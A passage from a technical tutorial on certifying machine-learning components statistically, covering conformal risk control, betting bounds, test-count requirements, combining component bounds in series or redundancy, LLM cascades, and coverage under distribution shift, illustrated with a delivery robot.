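- **Betting:** a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the expected loss is below some value R. After i cases the capital is the product of the factors 1 + ν(R − L), where L is the loss in a case and the stake ν depends only on earlier cases. If the expected loss is really R or more, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The upper bound is the smallest R at which it does.

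Bates and his co-authors recommend the betting bound for graded losses and the exact binomial limit for yes/no losses. They warn against the normal approximation, which can give too low a bound when failures are rare. The choice of bound matters for strict targets because, with no failures in n samples and 95% confidence, the empirical Bernstein bound is 8.6/n, nearly three times the exact limit. If a loss has no upper limit, no useful finite-sample bound exists without further assumptions.

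*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared the three bounds on 716 combinations of language model, dataset, confidence score and target. At strict targets, Hoeffding certified 51 combinations, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding sometimes certified combinations that empirical Bernstein did not.

Bates and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of about 1,000 calibration cases for α = 0.1 and 10,000 for α = 0.001. They based this on simulations and aimed for an upper bound within 10% of the true risk. Yes/no losses need far more data to reach that 10% target. If the true failure rate is 0.001, 10,000 cases will contain about ten failures, and with ten failures the exact 90% upper limit is 54% above the observed rate.

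*Conformal Risk Control* is a related method with a weaker guarantee. The original 2022 paper selects the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n+1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. The formula in effect gives the unseen case the worst possible loss. For yes/no losses the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction, and it has the same limitation: it bounds the expected loss averaged over calibration sets. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that a bound holding with high probability over the calibration data may be more relevant in practice. It is sensible to use conformal risk control when an average over many calibrations is what matters, or when data are too scarce for anything stronger. The name is no guide to which guarantee an engineer has obtained, since Kotte uses it for bounds that do hold with high probability.

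Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rises as λ increases. If it does rise, the expected loss can exceed α by almost any amount the range of losses allows, as the method's inventors showed. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a way to restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can be very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which roughly means that one extra case hardly affects the outcome of the calibration.

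### Choosing among several settings

Engineers often have to choose several settings at once, such as a confidence threshold, an image resolution and a number of frames to average, and raising a setting does not always reduce risk. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each combination of settings, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. Engineers certify a combination only if the calibration data would be very improbable under that hypothesis. For yes/no losses, the probability of x or fewer failures in n calibration examples under that hypothesis is at most P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ x).

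With N combinations, the engineers can require the probability of certifying each one, if it is unsafe, to be at most δ/N. By the union bound, the probability of certifying any unsafe combination is then at most δ. The engineers may choose any certified combination, even by comparing performance on the same data.

If the robot's engineers try 20 detector settings at δ = 0.05, each must pass at the level 0.0025, which raises the number of failure-free trips needed from 4,992 to 9,983. With 1,000 settings, they would need 3.3 times the original number. If the engineers can rank the settings in advance, they can avoid the extra trips by testing them in that order, each at the full δ, and stopping at the first that fails.

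None of these methods covers the choice of the network's millions of weights, but PAC-Bayes theory does. Instead of one network, it considers a distribution Q over networks, from which the system draws one at random. With probability at least 1−δ, the expected error under Q is at most

r + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where r is now the average training error under Q, P is a distribution that the engineers fixed before seeing the data, and KL measures how far training moved Q away from P. Lindemann and colleagues note that engineers can optimise such a bound during training. It is attractive when data are too scarce to set any aside, but the KL term can be large. If it were 1,000, a sharper version of the bound would still need about 3.4 million error-free trips to reach 3 × 10⁻⁴.

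### Counting the trips

A finite marginal bound requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration scores, because the position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ must be no larger than the number of scores, n. At this minimum, q is the largest calibration score, and about 37% of calibration sets still give a miss rate above α.

For 95% confidence, suppose the true failure rate is α. The probability of n trips without a failure is (1−α)ⁿ, and the engineers need this to be at most 5%:

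n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1−α) ≈ 3/α.

The last column of the table assumes a fleet that completes 1,000 trips a day.

| α | Trips for a finite marginal bound | Failure-free trips for 95% confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 299 | Under a day |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99,999 | 299,572 | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 3 million | 8 years |
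| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 30 million | 82 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 300 million | 820 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

The detector's budget of 6 × 10⁻⁴ requires 4,992 failure-free trips, and the range estimator's 3 × 10⁻⁴ requires 9,985. The same trips can serve both components, but each bound has its own chance of being wrong because of an unlucky calibration set, and these chances add up. For 95% confidence in both bounds together, the engineers can use δ = 0.025 for each, which raises the number of trips needed to 12,295.

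The engineers can label fewer trips if obstacles are rare. If one trip in ten has an obstacle, 498 trips with obstacles and no failures are enough to show that the detector meets its budget. The engineers then also need evidence that obstacles are that rare.

These are minimum numbers, and a component that only just meets its permitted failure rate will almost always fail the test. A range estimator with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 9,985 trips without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the permitted rate. Engineers who expect a few failures should plan a longer test, such as 15,800 trips with at most one failure or 21,000 with at most two.

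### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Commercial aviation uses a target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour for critical systems. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets such a target. By the formula above, the test would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. They also rejected the common workaround of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because this assumes that the programs fail independently, and testing that assumption at such low failure rates takes just as long.

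Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief with evidence. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only about a 50% chance of running another t hours without failure. A year without failure is therefore little evidence about how the system will perform over the next thousand years.

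Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are modestly safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

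This argument also applies to conformal methods. They depend on counts of the same rare events, and without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, moderate errors on ordinary trips can't be used to estimate how often extreme ones occur. Reducing the number of tests therefore requires other information.

**Prior evidence.** Engineers may have reason to trust a component before testing it, for instance because an earlier version worked well. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by researchers including Littlewood and Strigini, uses this partial belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the range estimator's failure rate is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of its budget. In the worst case, the rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ with probability 90% and just above the budget otherwise. About 2,770 failure-free trips then raise their confidence that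 it meets the budget to 95%. If their initial confidence is only 50%, they need about 10,900 trips, more than with no prior belief. If they are 90% confident that the rate is within the budget, but not that it is well below it, no number of failure-free trips can raise their worst-case confidence. The method therefore reduces the testing needed only when the prior belief is strong, and the engineers need evidence for that belief.

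**Importance sampling.** Engineers can test difficult cases more often than they occur and weight each result by the case's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose strong glare affects 1% of trips and the range estimator exceeds its margin only in glare. The estimator can then fail on up to 3% of glare trips and still meet an overall limit of 0.03%. Showing this takes 99 failure-free glare trips, instead of 9,985 ordinary ones. But the engineers must know how common glare is and be right that nothing else causes failures. If glare actually affects 3% of trips, the test shows only that the failure rate is below 0.09%, which is three times the limit.

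**Simulation.** A simulator can run millions of trips, but the result applies only to simulated trips. If the simulated and real failure rates differ by at most g, the engineers must add g to their bound. Without other evidence, they would need tens of thousands of real trips to show that g is below 10⁻⁴, so simulation saves little real testing unless the engineers have other grounds for trusting it. It is still a good way to find failures to fix before the real test.

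**Less demanding designs.** At 2 metres per second instead of 3, the robot needs only 1.33 metres to stop. It can tolerate much larger range errors, so the estimator is more likely to pass the same test. A separate backup sensor can reduce what engineers must show for each component on its own, provided they can justify an assumption about how often both fail together. Butler and Finelli's objection applies to that assumption.

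Direct testing is feasible for the robot because its budgets allow a few failures per 10,000 trips. With a budget of 10⁻⁹, nearly all the confidence would have to come from assumptions like these, so a reviewer should examine them at least as closely as the test results.

### Reusing the calibration data

Every formula above assumes that the component and the test were fixed before anyone looked at the calibration results. Suppose engineers train 20 detectors, each with a failure rate just above the budget, and test each on 4,992 trips. Each detector has about a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the engineers will submit a detector that passes. If they test all 20 on the same trips, the results will be correlated and the 64% figure will change, but choosing a detector because it passed still invalidates the 95% confidence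 level.

The betting bound has the same limitation. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) points out that it holds for one threshold chosen in advance, not for all thresholds at once. Engineers who choose a convenient threshold after looking at the whole curve need either a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, or a correction for having searched over thresholds.

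Learn then Test corrects for choosing from a fixed list of candidates by dividing δ by the number of candidates or by testing them in a fixed order. The list must include every candidate the engineers tried, including those they abandoned. It is often simpler to split the data, choose the model, score and threshold on one part, and use the other part only once, to compute the bound.

Retraining is harder to correct for. Suppose an engineer finds a glass door in the calibration set that the detector missed, adds similar pictures to the training data, and tests the new detector on the same set. The new detector then depends on the data used to test it. The engineer can't correct for this by dividing δ by the number of detectors the process could have produced, because that number has no set limit. Each retrained detector therefore needs fresh calibration data, which for the robot means thousands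 more trips.

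## Combining component bounds into a system bound

The right way to combine component bounds depends on how the system fails. The delivery robot's engineers had only three error budgets to add up, but a software agent built on a language model may take dozens of learned steps in one run, and some vehicles carry spare sensors so that a single failure does no harm. Components are in series if the failure of any one can make the system fail, and redundant if the system fails only when all of them fail.

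### Components in series

The robot's engineers combined components in series with the union bound. To prove it, count the components that fail in a run. The count is at least 1 whenever anything fails, so the probability that anything fails is at most the average count. The average count is the sum of the components' failure probabilities, however the failures are related:

P(at least one of K components fails) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K.

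If an agent takes 50 steps, each with a failure probability of 0.01, the union bound limits the failure probability of the whole run to 0.5. The actual probability is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.395, if the steps fail independently, and 0.01 if all the failures fall in the same runs. It reaches 0.5 only if no run contains more than one failure.

With calibration-conditional guarantees, the δ values also add up, as they did for the robot's two networks. If the engineers calibrate each of the 50 steps separately at δ = 0.05, the sum is 2.5, which leaves no confidence in the total. Each step needs δ = 0.001 for an overall confidence of 95%.

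Dividing α requires far more data than dividing δ, because the number of failure-free cases needed is roughly ln(1/δ)/α. Suppose ten components share a system limit of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Each must then meet a limit of 10⁻⁴ at δ = 0.005 and needs 52,981 failure-free cases, instead of the 2,995 that a single component would need. The smaller α increases the number tenfold, while the smaller δ multiplies it by less than 1.8.

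Marginal component bounds can also be summed, but the result is only a marginal bound on the system. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, points out that this sum does not bound the failure rate of the specific calibrated chain that an operator deploys.

When a system runs a component many times, each use needs a share of the error budget. In *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*, Bastani (2021) considers a program that counts the people in a list of up to N images by applying one detector to each. He calibrates the detector at α/N and δ/N. Dividing α is necessary because each image is another chance for a miss. Dividing δ is more cautious than necessary, because one calibration set fixes one threshold, and a bound on that threshold's miss rate is valid for all N images or for none.

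The agent's engineers need fewer runs if they label whole runs, as the robot's engineers did with whole trips. A 1% limit on the probability that a run fails allows each of the 50 steps to fail with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. If all the steps use the same model and threshold, showing this takes 14,978 steps without a failure, each from a different run so that the draws are independent. Labelling whole runs takes only 299 runs without a failure. These contain 14,950 steps, so the labelling effort is almost the same, but the agent completes about a fiftieth as many runs.

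### When probabilities can be multiplied

The figure of 0.395 came from multiplying the steps' success probabilities. Full independence is not necessary for this. Li shows that it is enough for each component to fail with probability at most α_k *among the cases in which all earlier components succeeded*. The probability that everything succeeds is then at least

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_K).

The proof multiplies the probability that component 1 succeeds by the probability that component 2 succeeds given that component 1 did, and so on.

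Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't provide this survival-conditional guarantee, because its coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose two components each fail on 1% of cases, but never on the same case. Component 2 then fails on 1/99 of the cases in which component 1 succeeds, which is slightly more than 1%. The system fails on 2% of cases, whereas the product rule would give 1.99%.

Engineers can obtain the stronger guarantee by calibrating the components in order. They fix the threshold of component 1, run it on fresh labelled cases, discard the cases on which it failed, and calibrate component 2 on the rest. But this gains little when budgets are strict. For the delivery robot's budgets of 6 × 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴, the product rule gives a system limit of 9.997 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻³ from the union bound. The union bound is the better choice for such budgets because it needs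 no assumption about how failures are related.

### Calibrating on the largest score

Engineers can avoid adding component bounds by calibrating the components together. They score each calibration case by its largest component score and apply split conformal prediction to those maximum scores, as the robot's engineers did with the largest error over time.

Testing the components jointly can give a tighter bound for two reasons. A case on which several components fail counts once instead of several times, and the engineers don't have to divide the budget in advance, so one component can use what another leaves unused. For the delivery robot, separate bounds on the detector and range estimator required 12,295 failure-free trips. Their budgets add up to 9 × 10⁻⁴, and a joint test at that level requires only 3,328 trips on which neither component fails.

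The scores must first be on comparable scales. The range estimator's score is in metres and the detector's is 1 minus a confidence, so a shared threshold on the raw scores would be meaningless. The engineers could divide each score by the largest value the system can tolerate, such as 0.4 metres for the range estimator, so that a score of 1 marks the limit for both components.

The main obstacle is that every calibration case needs a score from every component, so engineers must run the whole system on shared cases and label each case for each task. If they replace one component, they have to calibrate everything again.

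In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) tested joint calibration on three language-processing models run in sequence, which find the names in a sentence, link each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and assign it one of 18 types. Kotte reports joint coverage of 96.4%, using 1,000 calibration sentences from news articles and a target of 90%. The union bound gave 93.4%, and calibrating each model to 90% separately gave 86.5%.

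In Kotte's experiment, a sentence counts as covered if all three models are confident, even when they are wrong. Kotte's theorem allows scores that compare an output with the true answer, but the scores in the experiment use the label that the model itself predicted. For example, the linking score is 1 minus the model's rating of its own top-ranked entry, so a sentence can be covered even if the linker confidently attaches "Paris" in an article about France to the town in Texas. The calibration therefore predicts how often the models will be confident, which is of little use in a safety argument. Kotte also reports 100% coverage on Twitter posts after calibration on news, but this again shows only that the models' confidence stayed above the threshold.

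The experiment missed its own target at one setting, where joint coverage averaged 76.6% over five splits of the data against a target of 80%. Kotte attributes this to the shape of the score distribution at loose targets, but a distribution-free guarantee should hold for any shape. If the data are exchangeable, coverage can fall below the target on individual splits by chance, but its long-run average cannot.

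One of Kotte's checks suggests that the calibration and test sentences were not exchangeable. At a target of 95%, the name finder covered 90.6% of the test sentences. When Kotte pooled the two sets and split them at random 200 times, coverage averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The original test sentences were probably harder than the calibration sentences.

### Components that engineers cannot recalibrate

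Joint calibration is impossible when suppliers deliver finished components and release only a pass or fail for each test case. Li studies what engineers can still prove about such a chain. For two components, the calculation is exact:

P(either fails) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail).

Evidence that the two often fail together therefore lowers the bound.

For three or more components, adding the failure probabilities and subtracting the overlap of every pair can give a result far below the true system failure probability. Suppose three components fail on exactly the same 5% of runs. Their failure probabilities add up to 15%, and so do the three pairwise overlaps, so the formula gives zero when the true figure is 5%. In general, the formula gives a lower bound on the failure probability, but a safety argument needs an upper bound.

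Li's alternative subtracts fewer overlaps. It links the K components in a spanning tree, a set of K − 1 lines that connects all of them without forming a loop. The bound is the sum of the failure probabilities minus only the overlaps of the directly linked pairs. It can't be too low, because if m components fail in a run, at most m − 1 lines link them, so the run still counts at least once after the subtraction. In the example, the bound is 15% − 5% − 5% = 5%.

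No method can recover a system's exact failure probability from pairwise failure rates alone. Li constructs two cases in which three components each fail half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. The system fails in 73% of runs in one case and 96% in the other.

Li measured the gains over the union bound for a two-step security agent, using six open language models and two datasets. The agent sorts network traffic into five categories and then identifies the variant of the attack. The union bound on the failure rate was 10%. Li then ran both steps on the same cases and counted those on which either step failed. This gave an average upper limit of 8.6%, 13.7% tighter than the union bound. Combining separate limits for each step with a lower limit on their overlap improved on the union bound by only 0.6%.

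These comparisons mix a marginal guarantee, the 10%, with Li's limits, which hold with high confidence for particular calibrated thresholds. Adding the two steps' separate upper limits would have given a bound of 10.6%. Accounting for the overlap lowered it by about 0.7 percentage points, to 9.9%.

Li's direct count also needs a large audit. With about 400 test cases from one dataset and 109 from the other, it gave an average limit of 12.4%, which is worse than the union bound. It improved on the union bound only with 3,500 and 1,376 cases. If two components fail together with probability q, engineers need about 3/q cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure. For the delivery robot, an overlap of 10⁻⁴ would require about 30,000 trips, more than twice as many as certifying both networks separately. The correction is therefore of little use for strict budgets.

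A large measured overlap can also come from how engineers define the task. Li's original experiment had an average error correlation of 0.78, but the labels for the agent's attribution step merely renamed the traffic categories, so both steps failed together almost automatically. With a real attribution task, the correlation fell to 0.30.

### Cascades in which one model answers

The union bound is exact when no two components can fail in the same case. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called CompCRC. A cascade sends each question to a cheap language model and passes it on to a more expensive one if the cheap model's confidence is too low. The cascade accepts at most one model's answer, so its probability of accepting a wrong answer is exactly the sum of the probabilities of accepting a wrong answer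 from each model.

Each component's contribution to the system's risk must be measured over all questions, because engineers can add only probabilities that refer to the same population. If a model answers 10 out of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it contributes only 2 percentage points to the system's risk. Bastani makes a similar distinction for a person detector, which can have a low miss rate over all images and still miss most of the people if few images contain any.

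To certify a cascade, Sun and colleagues give each model a share of the total error budget and run the cascade on a separate set of questions for each model. A model that gives m accepted wrong answers in n questions passes if (m+1)/(n+1) is at most its share. They deploy the cascade only if every model passes.

They tested three models on exam questions, school mathematics and everyday reasoning. In their main comparison the budget was 0.45, which permits wrong answers on almost half of all questions. The cascade accepted wrong answers on 16.7%, 23.7% and 35.0% of test questions respectively. They chose this budget because both their method and a rival method passed at 0.45 on all three datasets, and they note that the guarantee doesn't cover a budget chosen this way.

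In these tests, the middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the cascade on all three datasets. In mathematics, it answered 86.7% of questions correctly, compared with 75.3% for the cascade.

Sun and colleagues' definition of risk leaves out some wrong answers. If no model is confident enough, the cascade returns the answer with the highest confidence, and they count the loss as zero even if that answer is wrong. This happened on only three of the 900 test questions. It could happen often with stricter thresholds, and a cascade that never accepted an answer would satisfy any budget while still giving users wrong answers.

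Fixed shares can also make a system fail even if its total risk is well within budget. In mathematics, the three models' corrected risks added up to 0.18, against a budget of 0.25. Sun and colleagues' method still rejected the cascade because the most expensive model's corrected risk was 3.12%, above its share of 3.07%.

### Redundant components

Suppose the delivery robot gets a second obstacle detector and brakes if either one reports an obstacle. The robot then misses an obstacle only if both detectors miss it. If each detector misses with probability at most 10⁻³, the bounds alone guarantee only that the joint miss probability is at most 10⁻³, because both detectors might miss exactly the same obstacles.

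If the detectors fail independently, the joint probability is 10⁻⁶. For two components with the same failure probability p and an error correlation ρ, it is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two detectors each miss an obstacle with probability p = 10⁻³ and their failures have correlation ρ = 0.1, both miss it with probability about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the figure for independent failures. When p is this small, ρ is close to the probability that one detector fails given that the other has failed, so a correlation of 0.1 means the spare detector also misses about one in ten of the obstacles the main one misses. Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the figure for independent failures.

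The table compares the two arrangements for components that each fail with probability 10⁻³.

| How the failures are related | In series: either fails | Redundant: both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same case | 2 × 10⁻³ | 0 |
| Independent | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Always in the same cases | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

For two components in series, ignoring the relation between their failures changes the estimated failure probability by at most a factor of two. In a redundant system, wrongly assuming independence can make the claimed failure probability a thousand times too low. Positive correlation lowers the failure rate in series but raises it in a redundant system. Li calculates that, for two components that each fail on 5% of cases, a correlation of 0.298 changes the failure rate from 9.75% to 8.33% in series and from 0.25% to 1.67% in a redundant system.

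Braking when either detector reports an obstacle can also cause more unnecessary stops. The detectors are in series for false alarms, meaning that a false alarm from either one stops the robot. If each raises a false alarm on 1% of trips, the robot may stop unnecessarily on up to 2%.

Engineers can test joint failures directly. About 30,000 trips without a joint miss would show that the pair fails at most once in 10,000 trips, however correlated their failures are. Showing that it fails at most once in a million trips would take about three million trips.

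### Mobileye's argument from independent sensing

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has argued that redundancy allows far less testing. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua make this argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) for three sensing subsystems that decide by majority vote. A dangerous error then requires at least two to be wrong at once. Suppose each errs with probability p, and any two err together with probability at most cp², where c = 1 if they are independent. There are three pairs, so by the union bound the majority errs with probability at most 3cp².

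With c = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Mobileye could then test each subsystem on the order of 10⁵ cases instead of testing the combined system on 10⁹. It later described a design with one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar (laser distance measurement), each able to perceive the surroundings alone.

The physical part of the argument has some force, because radar works in fog and darkness that can blind a camera, and a pattern that misleads an image network has no particular effect on a radar echo. But the conclusion depends on c, which testing the subsystems separately doesn't measure. If the subsystems' errors have a correlation of 0.1, c is about 5,600 and the majority is wrong with a probability of up to 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, more than 5,000 times the target. Showing by testing alone that joint errors are rare enough would take about as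 many cases as testing the whole system, which was Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software.

The subsystems may also fail from a common cause. Heavy snow degrades both cameras and lidar. Engineers may train both subsystems on data from the same roads, labeled by people who overlooked the same objects. Some tasks have no second channel. For example, neither radar nor lidar can detect whether a traffic light is red.

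An experiment gives further reason to doubt that components fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification and ran them on a million test cases. They reported in 1986 that the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Li's results suggest a similar problem for neural networks. On one dataset, the errors of the agent's two steps had a correlation of 0.513 when the same language model performed both steps and 0.509 when different models performed them. Shuffling the cases between the steps brought the correlation close to zero, so Li concludes that some cases are hard for every model. The two steps were different tasks, not redundant copies of one task, but the result is still a reason not to assume that different models err independently.

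### Passing prediction sets through a program

Engineers can add failure probabilities to find how often all the component bounds hold, but they also need to know what the system can output when those bounds hold. For the robot's brake controller, a proof covers every distance within 0.4 metres of the true one. More complicated programs combine many uncertain values. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) handles these with abstract interpretation, a program verification technique that runs a program on sets of possible values instead of single values.

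*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A program counts the entries above 5 dollars in a handwritten ledger, using a network that reads each digit. For four digits, conformal prediction returns the sets {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The first digit doesn't count, the fourth does, and the third counts whether it is a 6 or a 9. The second counts only if it is an 8, so the program returns the set {2, 3}.

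If all four prediction sets contain the true digit, the output set must contain the true count, because the program considers every combination of digits from those sets. If each set misses with probability at most 1%, then by the union bound the output set contains the true count with probability at least 96%. Engineers can therefore calibrate each network separately and later combine the results in a program they had not planned at the time. The sum of the miss probabilities has to include every network call the program makes.

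Checking every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Five images with four possible labels each give 1,024 combinations. Barnaby and colleagues reduce the work by replacing sets with intervals, so that {0, 8} becomes the range from 0 to 8. The answer remains valid but can become less precise. For example, the range includes 5, so a program that checks for fives would have to return "possibly", although the original set contained no 5.

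Simple interval arithmetic can also lose precision when a program uses one value twice. If x lies between 0 and 8, it puts x − x between −8 and 8, although the answer is always zero. Over a long program, such losses can make the output range too wide to be useful, even though it is still valid. When the whole program is known in advance, Ramalingam and colleagues add conformal calibration at intermediate points to narrow the sets again. In tests on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, the method met its coverage guarantee with sets of reasonable size.

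### Changing a component upstream

Engineers who replace a learned component cannot keep the bound on another learned component that takes its output as input, even if the two were calibrated separately. Suppose the robot's range estimator uses the boxes that the detector draws around obstacles. A new detector draws tighter boxes and also finds dark obstacles that the old one missed. The range estimator's code and weights are unchanged, but it now receives inputs that were absent from its calibration set. Its bound is therefore no longer valid, even if the new detector is better by every measure.

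The same happens when engineers change only a threshold. Suppose the middle model in a cascade answers 10 of every 100 questions and gets two wrong. If the engineers raise the first model's confidence threshold, the middle model may have to answer 40. At the same error rate, it would get eight wrong, and its contribution to the risk would rise from 2% to 8%. Sun and colleagues therefore freeze all thresholds before they certify any of the models.

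Engineers can sometimes design the interface between two components so that the downstream calibration stays valid when the upstream component changes. Li's agent runs the attribution step once for every traffic category in the classifier's prediction set. The run counts as covered if the set contains the true category and the attribution for that category is right. Li calibrates the attribution step on cases grouped by their true category, so its bound doesn't depend on which classifier precedes it. If the classifier is replaced, the new one needs its own calibration and any measured overlap between the two steps' errors is out of date, but the union bound still applies.

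For the robot, the engineers could write a contract that permits any box within ten pixels of the true one. They would then score the range estimator by its largest error over all permitted boxes. If they later changed the detector, they would only need to show that the new detector's boxes meet the contract. The resulting range bound is wider because it covers boxes that detectors may never draw. The engineers must also find this largest error in each frame, and they may underestimate it if they check only a sample of the permitted boxes.

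## When deployment differs from calibration

At 1,000 trips a day, the delivery robots take ten days to complete the 9,985 trips that the range estimator needs for calibration. If those ten days fall in July, the calibration set contains no snow or low winter sun. It is also less varied than its size suggests, because all the trips on one day share the same weather. Engineers who rely on the bound in January are falsely assuming that January trips are exchangeable with July ones.

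Exchangeability can fail in several other ways. The operator may send the robots to a new site, or new users may ask a language model different questions. Engineers may calibrate in a simulator whose images are cleaner than a real camera's. A supplier may update the network, so the calibration scores describe a version no longer in use. The system's own decisions may change its later inputs. For example, a robot that drives faster takes blurrier images. Attackers can also shift the inputs, but that requires a different kind of bound.

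### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, the new case is an independent draw from another, and the distance between the two is ε. Once the engineers have computed q, "the new score exceeds q" is a single event, so the shift can raise its probability by at most ε. Averaged over calibration sets, the probability of a miss is therefore at most

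α + ε.

A calibration-conditional guarantee weakens by the same amount. The full loss can occur. For example, if a new kind of trip replaces a share ε of the old ones and the error exceeds q on every new trip, the miss rate rises by almost ε.

With α = 0.1, a shift of ε = 0.01 raises the limit from 10% to 11%, which many users could accept. With α = 0.001, the same shift raises it from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times the target. With the range estimator's budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the limit would be about 34 times the target. More calibration data from the old distribution cannot reduce the added percentage point.

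*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that the distance that matters is between the scores, not the raw inputs. The distance between pictures from two sites may be close to 1, because hardly any picture from one site could have come from the other. But if the range errors have the same distribution at both sites, coverage doesn't change. Coverage can even rise if the errors at the new site vary less. Engineers can't tell which will happen without labelled trips from the new site.

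The number of trips needed to notice a shift of 0.01 depends on what the engineers can see:

- If 1% of trips are now of a new kind that anyone would recognise, such as trips in snow, 299 trips give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
- If the shift shows only as extra misses, at a rate of 0.011 instead of 0.001, the engineers need the true distances. Raising an alarm at two or more misses in 355 labelled trips gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the shift.
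- If the shift is only a change in the mix, such as 51% of trips after dark instead of 50%, they need about 21,000 trips for the same error rates.

Smaller shifts can also push the miss rate over a strict budget. A new kind of trip that occurs 3 times in 10,000 can raise the range estimator's miss rate to twice the permitted level, and the engineers need 9,985 trips, as many as in the original test, for a 95% chance of seeing even one. If they can label trips at the new site, they should calibrate there instead of trying to show that the two sites are alike.

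### Reweighting the calibration cases

Engineers sometimes know how the inputs have changed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between calibration and deployment, but the distribution of the true answer for a given input stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee in this case. Each input x has the same kind of weight as in importance sampling:

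w(x) = (density of x in deployment) / (density of x in calibration).

For a new input x, calibration case i then counts with the share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The new case's share is w(x) divided by the same sum, and the engineers treat its unknown score as infinite. They set q to the smallest score for which the shares of all scores no larger than it add up to at least 1−α. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

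Suppose the engineers have 10,000 calibration trips, 1,000 of them at night, and half of all trips on a new route will be at night. Each night trip then has weight 5 and each day trip 0.56. Tibshirani and his co-authors estimate the effective sample size with a common rule of thumb, dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here, weighting reduces it from 10,000 trips to 3,600.

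Strict targets require even more calibration data. A new night trip has a 5/10,005 share of the total weight, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴. This exceeds the range estimator's α of 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the weights on the finite scores add up to less than 1−α and the bound for every night trip is infinite. A finite bound would require about 16,700 calibration trips with the same mix, and the guarantee would still be only marginal.

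Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements of airplane wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a 90% target. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases. When they resampled the test cases to create a shift, its coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting brought it back to 90.8%. Coverage with weighting varied more from split to split than ordinary coverage had without the shift, because the effective sample was smaller. In this comparison, they knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

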